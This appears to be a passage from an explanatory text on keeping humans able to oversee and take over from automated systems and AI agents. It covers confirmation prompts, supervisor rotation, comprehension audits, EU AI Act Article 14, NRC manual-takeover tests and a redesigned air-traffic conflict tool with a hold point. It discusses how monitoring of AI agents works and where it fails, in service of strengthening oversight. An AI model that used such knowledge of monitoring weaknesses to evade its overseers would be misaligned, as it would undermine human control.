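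Deliberate friction adds effort before an important action to make people think about it. According to the NRC's guidelines, the usual "Are you sure?" message works badly because it appears just after the person has chosen the action, when they are still satisfied with their choice, and because they tend to check the type of action instead of what it will affect. Someone who wants to delete a file will confirm the deletion without noticing that they have selected the wrong file.

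A better message in the online shop would read, "This command will change the addresses of 40,000 customers." A developer who meant to change one address would have a clear reason to stop. But such messages should be rare to avoid approval fatigue.

Rotating staff between supervising an agent and doing the work themselves gives them a break from monitoring and helps them keep their skills. The NRC likewise recommends giving operators intermittent periods of manual control. But each new supervisor has to learn what the agent is doing. If people swap every half hour and each briefing takes three minutes, the new supervisor spends a tenth of that time being briefed, and the outgoing one spends just as long giving the briefing.

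A comprehension audit checks whether supervisors understand the work they are responsible for. An auditor could ask the developer to explain, without the agent's help, which files the agent changed, where the warehouse keeps its copy of an address, and what happens if a customer changes their address after a parcel ships. The audit resembles SAGAT, but it tests understanding of finished work. If scores are low, the team could give the agent smaller tasks or require closer review.

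Existing studies provide better evidence that these problems exist than that the proposals would solve them. A fair test of comprehension audits, for example, would check whether audited teams find more planted errors as well as whether they give the auditor better answers. Better answers alone might mean only that people had learned to prepare for the questions, not that they had become better supervisors.

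### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and detect unexpected behaviour
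- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

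The reference to a safe state is important for continuous tasks because air traffic software that simply stops would leave two airliners on crossing tracks. But Article 14 sets no time limit for intervention and no minimum rate for detecting errors, so a stop button could appear to meet the requirement even if operators usually press it too late. Providers need performance tests to show that oversight works in practice.

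The law has limited reach in the two running examples. A coding agent for an online shop would not normally be high-risk under the Act. Aviation safety systems come mainly under separate EU aviation law.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Providers should check the current timetable before relying on the original date.

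### Testing whether people can take over

In its plan for reviewing nuclear safety reports, the NRC (2016) describes a test for manual actions that a plant's safety analysis relies on. The test compares the time operators need for an action with the time they have. Analysts estimate both times, and a separate group then checks the estimates, using at least two methods if the difference between the two times is small, such as less than 30 minutes.

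The plant's crews then perform the action in real time in a realistic simulator. For an existing plant, every crew takes part. If the plan depends on operators responding to a failure of the digital protection system, the scenarios should include a range of such failures and problems with the displays and controls.

The crews' average time must be no longer than the analysts' estimate, and each crew's time, plus a safety margin, must be shorter than the time available. The second requirement matters because the average can be acceptable even when one crew is dangerously slow. For example, if operators have 110 seconds to correct an error and four crews take 40, 45, 50 and 125 seconds, the average is only 65 seconds, but the slowest crew is 15 seconds too late.

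If the design fails, the plant's owner has to change it and test it again. The NRC says that if no manual approach succeeds, the owner should consider automation. After a design passes, the owner has to keep checking that operators can still perform the action, because changes in equipment, procedures or training could outdate the original result.

The total time shows whether people succeeded but not why they failed. A test of bundled automation should therefore record several results separately:

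| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the situation | Whether operators knew the facts they would need to take over |
| Time from the first available sign to detection | Whether they noticed the problem |
| Time from detection to a safe outcome | Whether they could understand and correct it |
| Share of takeovers completed in the time available | Whether oversight worked |
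| Unnecessary interventions in correct runs | Whether they achieved this by interrupting too often |
| Workload | Whether they had any capacity left for another problem |

The researchers should ask the awareness questions in runs without a failure, or put them to participants who don't face the failure. Otherwise, a question about altitude could lead a controller to check the altitude and find the error. The researchers should time detection from when the first sign of the error becomes available, but measure the available time from when the error occurs, because any delay in reporting the error is part of the design being tested.

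A small test can leave a lot of uncertainty. If eight crews each face one failure and all succeed, the crews' true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). It would take 59 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 5%. Even if a plant tests every crew, each crew could perform differently on another day.

### Redesigning the bundled task

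These rules can improve the process in the earlier example, where software resolves a conflict in six 20-second steps and reports only at the end. The software chooses an occupied altitude at 40 seconds and starts sending the message to the pilot at 80 seconds.

In the redesigned version, the software shows the controller its chosen altitude after the third step, at 60 seconds. A side view of nearby traffic appears beside it, drawn directly from the radar so that it includes any aircraft the software has missed. The software composes the message while the controller looks, then waits at a hold point before sending it.

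As before, noticing and understanding the report takes 25 seconds, so a controller who responds at once finishes at 85 seconds. If the plan is safe, the message goes out only 5 seconds later than before. If the plan is unsafe, the controller corrects it by 100 seconds, before the airliner begins to descend.

The hold point also changes the deadline, because the descent can't begin until the controller approves it. Without the hold point, the controller has to find the error before 150 seconds, when the descending airliner gets too close to the third aircraft. The remaining danger is that a busy controller never responds, leaving the original conflict unresolved.

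Suppose the two original airliners will come too close after 300 seconds. Sending the message takes 20 seconds and the descent takes up to 90, so someone has to approve the plan by 190 seconds. If the controller has not responded by 120 seconds, the software alerts a colleague. The colleague needs 25 seconds to notice and understand the problem and another 15 to correct it if necessary, and so would finish by 160 seconds.

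Each change has a drawback. The table is based on an assumed 12 conflicts an hour in the sector, two of which the controller handles by hand to stay in practice.

| Change | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An early report with a separate view of traffic, followed by a hold point | The controller can find a bad altitude before the pilot receives it | 25 seconds of attention per conflict, or about 4 minutes an hour for ten conflicts, and at least 5 seconds' delay each time |
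| Separate controls to edit the plan, cancel it or take over | The controller can correct one part without redoing the rest | 15 seconds when a correction is necessary, plus training |
| An alert to a colleague after 120 seconds | A busy controller doesn't leave the conflict unresolved | Up to 40 seconds of the colleague's time per alert, and a second person has to be available |
| Two conflicts an hour by hand, chosen before the software starts on them | The controller keeps practising the whole task | About 3 minutes an hour, if each takes 90 seconds more attention than the bundled version |
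| A final report that the aircraft has complied | The controller can find errors that happen after approval | No extra time, because the bundled version already has this report |

In a normal hour, the reviews and manual work would take about 7 minutes more than the original version, or 12% of the controller's time. That could be acceptable in a quiet sector but too much in a busy one. The controller could do the manual work at quieter times, which would also avoid a handover during a conflict.

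The hold point's 25-second review is worthwhile if the software makes such an error more than about once in 7,200 runs, according to the earlier break-even calculation with the same assumptions about harm and how many errors controllers catch. If inattentive controllers catch only 30% of errors with the early report, the review is worthwhile only if the software errs more than about once in 1,200 runs.

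An acceptance test should include two failures, each given to separate participants after many correct runs. In the first, the software overlooks the third aircraft, which tests whether controllers use the hold point to find a bad plan. In the second, suggested earlier, the plan is correct but the software wrongly records that the pilot has complied. This would show whether controllers stop paying attention after approving the plan.
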